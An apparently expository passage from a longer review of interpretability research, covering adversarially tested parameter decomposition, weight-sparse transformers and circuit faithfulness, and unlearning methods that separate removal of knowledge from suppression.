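Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces. The method's immediate predecessor tested random combinations, but a decomposition can pass nearly all of those tests and still have serious faults. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals only, they could find particular removals that made the output worse than random guessing. They therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to damage the output as much as possible. It can't remove a piece with an importance of 1, so any damage means the importances are wrong.

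This is much stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which a circuit can pass while leaving out two parts whose effects cancel. The adversary would remove only one of them, which changes the output, so both count as necessary.

But an adversary that could choose removals freely for each text would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all of them on or all off, the total shift is zero. An adversary that removes only the 500 downward ones raises the logit by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by almost 150. A model with features in superposition always has some noise like this, and nobody would want to list all 1,000 pieces in the explanation. So when Bushnaq and colleagues test a decomposition, they make the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts. The noise differs from text to text, so the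 adversary does best by finding faults that affect many texts.

### Why descriptions have to add up

The main reason for such a strict test is to make explanations of single prompts combine into an explanation of the model. Suppose the set of pieces S₁ explains the model's output on input x₁, and S₂ explains its output on x₂. If f(x | S) is the output on x with only the pieces in S switched on, the two explanations add up when

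f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

The union contains every piece needed for x₁, plus some extra pieces. If no combination of the extra pieces makes a difference, the first condition holds, and the second holds for the same reason. A researcher could then merge explanations of single prompts into an account of bracket closing, merge that with an account of pronouns, and keep merging towards an account of the whole model.

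Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately bad decomposition to show what goes wrong without this requirement. It has one made-up piece for every input in the training data, and each piece produces the right output for its own input. One more piece is added so that all the pieces sum to the original weights.

A model with a single weight is enough to see the problem. Suppose the weight is 2, so that the model doubles its input, and the training data are the numbers 1, 3 and 5. The bad decomposition has pieces P₁, P₃ and P₅, each equal to 2, and a leftover piece R equal to −4. They add up to 2, as required. Here is what happens when the input is 1 and the right output is 2:

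| Pieces switched on | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 2 |
| P₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| P₁ and P₃ | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ and R | −2 | −2 |

The decomposition passes two tests, because its pieces sum to the original weight and each input needs only one of them. But the explanations for 1 and 3 can't be combined, because using the pieces for 1 and 3 together gives the wrong answer for both numbers. The correct decomposition has a single piece, which every input needs.

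With real weight matrices, someone could make up such pieces from the model's outputs alone. The result would be a lookup table, useless for any input that isn't in it.

A catalogue with one circuit per task is better than this in two ways. Its circuits consist of the model's own heads and edges, so nobody can make up a part or count it twice. Each circuit covers a whole class of prompts, and good ones work on new prompts of the same kind. But a circuit that works alone can still fail when combined with another. Suppose part a adds 2 to the logit difference on one task, and part c subtracts 3. A circuit that contains a and omits c does the task perfectly. If the circuit for a second task contains c, the union of the two circuits gets the first task wrong, with a total of −1. The usual faithfulness test would not reveal this, because it runs one circuit at a time.

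The mixture experiment by Rai and colleagues comes closest to testing whether circuits for separate tasks can be combined. Their circuit for a mixture of addition and entity binding consisted almost entirely of edges from the two separate circuits, and it was faithful on both tasks. This is encouraging, but the search used both kinds of prompt, so it could leave out edges that interfered. A better test, which would be easy to run, is to evaluate the full union of two published circuits on both tasks.

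The catalogue becomes more like the lookup table as its tasks get narrower. If every wording and name order needs its own circuit, the catalogue has more entries and is less useful for predicting how the model will handle a new prompt. It also needs a rule for deciding which circuit applies to an unlabelled prompt. In parameter decomposition, the importance network does that job, but it is a large network that nobody has explained.

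### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. In a separate test, allowing eight times as many pieces did not increase the number used, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

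The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With every unneeded piece switched off, the remaining pieces predict text about as well as the model did after 12% of its training. With random removals, the figure is 27%. For the same number of active parts, the pieces predict text better than transcoders trained in the standard way. This advantage disappears when both methods are trained for the same goal, although the pieces then perform better than transcoders on goals they weren't trained for.

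Many pieces have a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among texts that activate a piece, pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features. Some pieces are polysemantic. One responds to female names and words about women, but also to various scientific contexts.

The results for attention are the most relevant to task circuits, because most published circuits use whole heads as their parts. In the model's second layer, every piece that determines where heads attend spans more than one head. One pair of pieces makes the model attend to recent tokens, and both are needed for nearly every token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. A researcher looking for a "previous-token head" would have found one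 of these heads and missed the others.

Even that head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The piece that looks for recent tokens also combines with a third piece, which marks punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to make several heads attend to the last such boundary. So one operation can span several heads, one head can take part in several operations, and two operations can share a piece. In this case, using better parts has not eliminated the sharing.

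### Fourteen pieces or 158

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and they ran two searches for the pieces responsible. In the lenient search, they looked for a small set of pieces that predicts ">" with everything else switched off, which is roughly what most circuit methods do. This search kept 14 pieces. The second search kept 158, because the prediction had to survive while an adversary chose what else to remove. The 14 pieces fail completely under the same attack.

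One experiment suggests that the larger set is closer to the truth. When the researchers removed the output pieces of the second layer's attention from the intact model, at the last position, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. They then removed these pieces from the 158-piece set:

| Where the attention outputs were removed | Probability of ">" afterwards |
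|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.015 |
| 158-piece set, everything else off | about 1.000 |
| 158-piece set, adversary choosing what else to remove | 0.021 |

The lenient test implies that this layer's attention is irrelevant, while the adversarial test gives almost the same result as the intact model.

In a second case, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The lenient search found six pieces, in two paths that are easy to follow. One carries something like "female" forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns more likely. Alone, the six pieces raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, because they leave out the routes that favour other words. When an adversary could switch some of those routes back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

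The adversarial search kept 150 pieces for this prediction, and the two paths were the strongest routes among them. The six pieces are therefore a fair summary of the main reasons for the answer, but they don't reliably show which pieces the model could do without.

The exact sizes depend on the settings. For "her", the penalty on the number of pieces was about 11 times as strong in the lenient search as in the adversarial one, which must account for some of the gap between six and 150. For the bracket, it was only twice as strong, so that comparison is fairer. The adversary was weak, with only four steps to find the worst removals. But it still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443 with all 150 pieces protected, so the larger set is incomplete too. That set may also include pieces that do little in normal use, kept mainly because an adversary could exploit them.

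The adversarial sets for similar prompts share many pieces. Of the 150 pieces for "The princess lost her", 95 also appear at the same positions among the 160 for "The prince lost his", an overlap of 0.44. As expected, the second set does not include the pieces that carry "female" forward.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. The doubt is strongest for methods that learn a switch for every edge, such as the one Chen and colleagues used to find twenty different IOI circuits. A circuit made of a few dozen whole heads has fewer opportunities for chance cancellations. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, but other researchers could run the same check on published circuits by letting an adversary choose which excluded parts to restore.

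### How much attack a decomposition should survive

The decomposition itself fails under a long enough attack. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original model's, using a divergence that is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability:

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
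| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing only "unneeded" pieces makes the model far worse than this uniform model. These pieces therefore don't meet the strict definition of unneeded, and the guarantee that explanations add up no longer holds.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, since a long attack may be exploiting noise. They suggest that a decomposition only has to survive the removals someone might actually make when studying or editing the model. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how robust a decomposition must be before a million explanations can be combined, and they say they don't know. They think decompositions can be made much more robust than theirs.

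The model is also tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has more than 400 million parameters, at least six times as many as the model it describes. The method would also have difficulty separating mechanisms in the same layer that are all active on every token, because it distinguishes pieces by when they matter. The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not what the pieces compute together.

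Applying the method to only a few prompts would take less compute, but the result could again misdescribe the original model. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used the earlier, random-removal method on GPT-2 Small with just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, including some tied to only one athlete. But they warn that when the data use only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused pieces, so the result no longer describes the original. They reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time. Decomposing a model on the prompts for a single task would carry the same risk.

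### Training a model with few weights

Some researchers change the model instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many of its parts, so there should be less superposition to undo.

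They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned an on–off switch for every node. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Nodes that were switched off were left out of the circuit and fixed at their average values. They looked for the smallest circuit that gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

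Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same performance in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One of their circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges.

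The circuit's main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the model, but 32 of them play no role in this task. Some nodes have the same meaning across all the training text, but others don't. In a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, the main parts have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task first. They also acknowledge that nodes in the more complex circuits still do several jobs.

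These results support the mechanism claim better than the division claim. A circuit can be small and still share parts with other circuits. To show that the model divides by task, the researchers would have to ablate one task's circuit and measure the damage to the other 19 tasks. Sparse training does make individual circuits 16 times smaller, which is useful even if they overlap.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks that translate between the two. When they changed a "single or double quote" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. If this works more widely, a sparse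 model could help explain a dense one, though, like a transcoder, it might work differently from the model it is meant to explain.

Removing weights from a trained model doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning up to 70% of the weights in image-recognition transformers made their circuits slightly larger on average. A model probably has to learn with few connections in order to organise itself around them. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* treats the degree of sparsity as one of the factors that can change a claim about circuits, and compares 416-million-parameter models in which 0% to 90% of the weights are zero.

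### Readable circuits that may be wrong

A circuit can be small and easy to understand without being what the model does. A researcher who repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and that these look interpretable. But some of the circuits did not match the intact model:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked for circuits that follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the model would normally write "he" or "she". The search found one with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about ten.
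- **Missing attention.** In the intact model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly, and the circuit works only because its remaining parts ignore every word except names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responds to male names in the intact model and to female names in the circuit.
- **Different mistakes.** On a simplified version of IOI, the search used only prompts with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on such prompts.

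The result for the nonsense task is the most worrying, because the model has no such behaviour to explain. The search assembled the behaviour from parts that the model uses for other things. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher studying a new behaviour wouldn't know how large a real circuit should be.

The ablation method may be partly to blame. The researcher mostly set nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages usually gave larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and the researcher suspects that these were more faithful. The criticism applies to the method of finding circuits, not to sparse training, so a sparse model could still be easier to understand even if that method is poor.

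Gao and colleagues accept that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Their best defence is a prediction about the full, unpruned model. In their account of list nesting, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and the error varied with the strength of the signal. Dense models of similar ability also made it.

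This is much better evidence than a faithfulness score, because we wouldn't expect a circuit that worked only in isolation to predict the intact model's mistakes. But it covers only one circuit, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple. Testing a similar prediction for each of the 20 tasks, or testing each circuit adversarially, would show how typical that success is.

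### What one weight does across all text

Sparse models also let researchers study weights without choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when single weights in MLP blocks matter. They set each weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for recognising those places. One rule is that the current word is "import" or "from".

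They tested each rule by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's average loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of the first figure and one minus the second, here 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75, and it could apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that says "always" would otherwise pass.

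The strictest version of the test used ten new samples of text that had played no part in writing or choosing the rule:

| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, English stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, English stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The abstract's figure of 12–31% comes from a less strict test. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. The share that passes depends on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every language model tried.

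Comparing the two story models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture but differ in whether training forced weights to zero. The comparison suggests that single weights are reasonable units in a sparse model but poor ones in a dense model. In a dense model, a method such as parameter decomposition would first have to find better units.

Weights from the quote-closing circuit show how much the form of the description matters. One of them stops the model from closing a string too early. When rules could mention only the current token, the best rule for this weight scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also mention the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that a short rule can't express. A neuron that seems to detect numbers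 has nine incoming weights, and different ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

This partly answers the objection about unfaithful circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim change one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model running, so their rules can't depend on the unusual conditions inside a pruned circuit. But this method can miss weights that can substitute for each other, and most of the surviving weights have no reliable rule.

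The rules also show only when a weight matters, not what it does or which other weights it works with. For the six-part model, an equivalent list would record that part b matters for questions about countries, but not that b retrieves facts or that c, d and e depend on it.

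## Removing one behaviour without harming others

Developers sometimes want a model to lose one ability, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, and keep the rest. This seems impossible when the ability shares parts with other behaviours, because removing those parts harms the other behaviours too. Li and Subramani found roughly this when they ablated whole components.

But the argument only covers edits that delete whole parts, and it can fail in three ways:

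- An edit can be finer than the part. In the two-term weight matrix, subtracting one term disabled task A and left task B working.
- An edit can block a behaviour in some contexts and leave all the parts in place, as when a model learns to refuse questions about a topic.
- Further training can repair the damage, by rebuilding what the other behaviours lost or by moving them to different parts.

### What counts as removal

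When a model stops showing a behaviour, it may have lost the ability (removal) or kept the ability without using it (suppression). Either change can also harm other behaviours.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give removal a strict definition. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. An unlearning method succeeds if

distance(edited models, models retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

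where τ is a small tolerance. The comparison is between distributions of models, because training involves chance and never gives quite the same model twice. Under this definition, the goal is not to get every question about F wrong. A retrained model might still guess some answers from other things it knows, so a model that refuses every question has not matched it.

Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers often test how quickly the ability returns with a little further training. If it returns much faster than a model without the ability could learn it, the edit mostly suppressed the ability rather than erasing it.

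### Training a model so that biology can come out

Sharing is partly a result of training, so researchers can try to reduce it from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) does this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for one subject and controls which weights each training text can change. The main experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

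| Training text | How the model processes it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whole model runs | Reserved part only |
| A small share of other text | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |
| The rest | Whole model runs | All |

The first rule keeps biology text from changing the rest of the model. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

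They then measured how much biology text the model needed to regain its normal performance on biology. It needed 92 million tokens. Models trained on data without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strictly the researchers had filtered related subjects. A similar model treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method, needed only 13 million. By this test, zeroing the reserved part came close to true removal, while RMU mostly suppressed the knowledge. However, the model with the reserved part needed about 6% more computing power to learn general knowledge.

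A model can have a part for biology if its developers train it to have one, but we can't infer from this whether ordinary models have such parts.

### Six models with different amounts of sharing

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used the same training method to test whether unlearning biology does more collateral damage to a model that mixes biology with other knowledge. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method but kept the same model, so other differences could have explained their results.

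Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same design on about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which about 3.7% came from biology articles. One model had ordinary training throughout. The other five used gradient masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers did not delete the reserved part afterwards and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

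To check that the models differed, they averaged each model's final-layer activity over each text to get one point per text, using 1,024 texts per subject. They then measured how far the biology points lay from the others. On three different measures, the separation increased with masking. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into two groups. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the training had treated like any other non-biology text, also moved away from the remaining subjects, but only a quarter to a third as far.

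The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same amount of forgetting. They measured this damage when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the model assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token on average.

| Method | How it works | Damage elsewhere, most separated models against the ordinary one |
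|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes predictions worse on biology text and better on other text | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes internal activity on biology text in random directions and holds it steady on other text | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text and pushes the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times lower |

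Gradient ascent gave the clearest results, and the models split into the same two groups as before. With weight divergence, the differences were so small that the error ranges overlapped. This method never trains on biology text and only lets biology decay, which might be why separation helped it less. RMU did so little damage to begin with that a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

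Knowledge close to biology is harder to protect, because none of the methods trained on it. Under gradient ascent, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much of this knowledge as the separated models. The ordinary model also lost more under weight divergence, but the error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, there was no clear order.

This is good evidence that mixing causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. But the experiment doesn't isolate mixing completely because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, changing the training procedure may have changed other properties too. In particular, gradient masking both separates biology from other knowledge and concentrates it in a small set of weights, and either change could make unlearning easier. There was also only one model at each level of masking. The measures of separation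 compare average activity in the last layer, so they don't show whether two subjects use the same heads or the same operations.

The researchers also measured biology loss right after unlearning and did not test how fast the knowledge came back. In the earlier study, RMU's effect was easy to reverse. Biology knowledge may therefore only be easier to suppress cleanly in the separated models, which is useful but weaker than removing it.

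### Pruning a network down to one skill

If a model consisted of separate circuits, keeping one and deleting the rest would produce a specialist. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with small networks trained on an artificial task. Each input is a string of bits. Some bits specify which others to check, and the network must answer whether the number of 1s among the checked bits is odd or even. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of such problems, each with three simple skills and one that combines them.

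They ranked neurons by how much ablating each one affected the first combined skill, and deleted the least important. They kept pruning as long as a short period of retraining could bring that skill back to 98% accuracy. In many networks, a little further training could also recover some of the second combined skill, which the pruning had ignored. The retraining was too short to learn such a skill from nothing, so some of the mechanism behind the second skill must have survived.

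The amount that survived varied a lot with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove the second one permanently. Networks with the same design and training data can therefore differ in how separable their skills are, so a result from one trained model may not hold for another.

A sparsity penalty helped. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 more steps on the first combined skill and added a penalty equal to the sum, over neurons, of

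√(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The training penalty for each neuron is the length of its weight vector. Shrinking a neuron from length 1 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as shrinking one from 5 to 4, so training tends to eliminate weak neurons completely. In the example described in detail, this allowed heavier pruning, and the second skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning. The extra training on one skill may partly explain this result, since it also gave the network time to forget the other.

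They also pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. Performance fell quickly as they removed neurons, but retraining on Python restored it. After enough retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. In one comparison, they removed half the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. When the model pruned by importance had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

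Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no separate "Python" neurons, or at least none that they can find with their scores. The scores tracked the true effects of ablation fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a log scale) but hardly at all for residual-stream dimensions (0.05), so pruning dimensions by score was close to pruning them at random. The researchers also tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know whether the pruning removed other abilities, or whether those would have come back as easily.

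### Whether it helps to know the location

Researchers look for circuits partly in the hope that locating a behaviour will help them remove it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason to doubt this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a study of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activity at one point in the model, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix.

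Facts were no easier to edit in the layers where tracing had located them. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success in one variant, which was designed to resemble the tracing procedure, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

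The tracing may still be correct. All layers write to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information from another. The location of a fact matters less if the aim is only to change the answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a stark difference between ways of choosing where to edit a model. Some methods look for parts with a large effect on the output, which can include the parts that extract an answer from the residual stream after earlier MLP blocks have looked it up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* instead targets the lookup, because if the fact still enters the stream, someone may find another way to extract it. On this view, researchers need to know what a part does as well as how much it affects the output.

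A more controlled test requires knowing for certain where the information is, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where to store it. They taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, facts about invented authors. For the facts to be forgotten later, they trained only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of MLP neurons. They then ran each of four unlearning methods twice, once on those neurons and once on a different random 10%.

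Targeting the right neurons gave no measurable advantage. Across 16 comparisons of how well the models forgot one set of facts and kept the rest, no difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Lee and colleagues then tried a more direct method, training the chosen neurons to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the unwanted facts. This worked about as well with the wrong neurons as with the right ones.

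The right neurons haven't changed, so the wrong ones can only block the facts by cancelling what the right ones contribute. This is suppression, but the study measured the models' outputs and didn't try to recover the facts.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The people whose details were to be removed were in different groups from those whose details were to be kept.

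Each method's score is the probability that it changed a randomly chosen target weight more distinctively than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 means it identified the target weights no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored only 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, which was given the target weights and scored 0.915.

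The researchers then trained each model briefly on other people's details and prompted it 200 times about each forgotten person. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details, such as phone numbers, it was no better than SimNPO. OracleGrad uses a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come only from location. Running the same objective on an equally large set of wrong weights would show whether it does.

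The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues found that where a model is edited matters little for making it stop giving an answer, while Boglioni and colleagues found some evidence that it matters for keeping the answer from coming back. OracleGrad also did little harm to general ability, even though it edited weights trained on ordinary text. It changes the value of a shared weight without deleting it, which makes it a good example of an edit that is finer than the part.

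*CLUE* (2025) uses task circuits to decide how to fine-tune each neuron, including those the circuits share. It finds one circuit for the material to forget and another for the material to keep, turns both into logical constraints, and uses a solver to sort neurons into three groups: those needed only for the first, those needed only for the second, and "conflict" neurons needed for both. It then fine-tunes each group differently. The paper reports more forgetting and less collateral damage than other ways of choosing neurons.

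It also points out two limits. The circuits stay fixed while fine-tuning changes the model, so the sorting can go out of date. When there are several behaviours to keep, a neuron may conflict with any combination of them, and the method doesn't treat each combination separately. Calling a neuron "conflicted" also doesn't distinguish reuse from superposition.

### Rewriting one piece by hand

Parameter decomposition should make finer edits possible, because each of its pieces has one input direction and one output direction. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in their small language model with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output direction of one of these pieces so that it strongly favours the letter "o". The model then tends to complete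 emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this with training adapters, small additions to the same matrix. The adapters learned to produce the "o" and leave the surrounding text unchanged. To measure side effects, they compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on general text.

| Edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
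|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| Adapter, 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore beat an edit based on understanding the piece. But the hand edit needed no training examples, and the researchers had used the same piece to find the examples for the adapters. They describe the result as very preliminary and the task as cherry-picked, since the model has a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit also redirects a behaviour without deleting anything, so it tests precision more than removal.

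### Features that remain after the output stops

Most unlearning methods seem to leave the knowledge they target in place. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, a 2025 benchmark, locates sets of weights that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing methods barely changed these weights and mostly kept the model from using them. Directly ablating these weights removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover.

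In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied why this happens using a model simple enough to follow completely. The model compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same line and trained the model to stop outputting B.

Deleting the shared direction removed B but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. No linear edit could have avoided this. Suppose the directions of A and B have length 1 and a dot product of ρ. Any linear map that deletes B and leaves A unchanged must stretch some other direction by a factor of at least

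1 / √(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6, the factor is 1.25, which may be harmless. With ρ = 0.99, it is about 7, so the edit greatly magnifies anything in the stretched direction. With ρ = 1 or −1, no such map exists. An edit can therefore target one feature within a shared part, but the stretching increases as the features get closer to sharing a direction.

Training the output to ignore B avoided the damage to A but didn't remove B. In 100 models trained this way, the chance that an input with B produced a higher B output than an input without it was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring one number, the offset that determines when the B output turns on, raised this chance to 0.815. Another change also made the B output larger, but mostly on inputs *without* B. A convincing test of recovery therefore has to include inputs without the feature.

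The signal survived because the researchers had frozen the part of the model that stores the features. When they let that part train as fast as the rest, B's stored strength fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the offset no longer helped, although more flexible detectors could still find traces of B. Training only the 15 other outputs also weakened B, because B interferes with them. Continued training on the abilities a developer wants to keep might therefore turn suppression into something closer to removal, at least in models where the features interfere.

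Later edits can also partly reverse an earlier one. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, erased several facts one after another in three small language models. In one model, erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised the loss on it from 0.05 to 8.91, but the loss fell to 4.85 after two other facts were erased. The fact was still far from fully restored, since a loss of 4.85 corresponds to a probability below 1% per token. A second model showed a smaller recovery, and the third had barely learned the fact before the erasures.

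The order of the edits also affected the collateral damage. In one model, the loss on a fact about the Colosseum was 0.85 when Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower fact before the Louvre fact, and 6.50 when he reversed the order. He used only six facts and did not repeat the runs with different settings, but the results suggest that developers should repeat their checks after each new edit.

### When two behaviours need the same operation

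So far, the unwanted behaviour has usually had something of its own to remove, like part c in the six-part model. But suppose a developer wants a model to stop repeating phone numbers from its prompt and to keep repeating names, and the same induction heads do both in the same way. No part, direction or weight is then specific to copying phone numbers. "Removing only that behaviour" could mean at least three things:

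- **Adding a condition.** The model learns to detect phone numbers and block the copying. It behaves as the developer wanted, but the operation still works on phone numbers, and anything that disables the detector brings the behaviour back. This is suppression, however precise it is.
- **Replacing the operation.** Training removes the general copying operation and builds narrower ones for names, code and so on. The model really can't copy phone numbers any more, but it may also fail on kinds of text that nobody thought to include.
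- **Matching a model that never saw the data.** A model trained without phone numbers would probably still learn induction from other text, and could then copy phone numbers too. By the retraining standard, the ability should stay.

Yoon and colleagues discuss a related problem with removing facts. If the fact that Paris is the capital of France has to be removed from a model, it isn't clear whether the model may still output that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to decide this, because it can't be settled by analysing the model's parts. They also consider a model that learned to reason by training on mathematical solutions used without authorisation. Blocking the original problems would leave the general skill in place. Under their definition, the skill should be removed only if a model retrained without those solutions would lack it.

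Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is a step in a wanted one. In another experiment by Michaud and colleagues, 27 of 40 networks learned a combined skill when they also practised its four simple component skills. None of the 40 networks that practised only the combined skill learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The researchers suggest that the successful networks work out the simple answers first and then combine them. If so, a developer could train such a network to stop giving one of the simple answers, but the network would still have to compute that answer to perform the combined skill.
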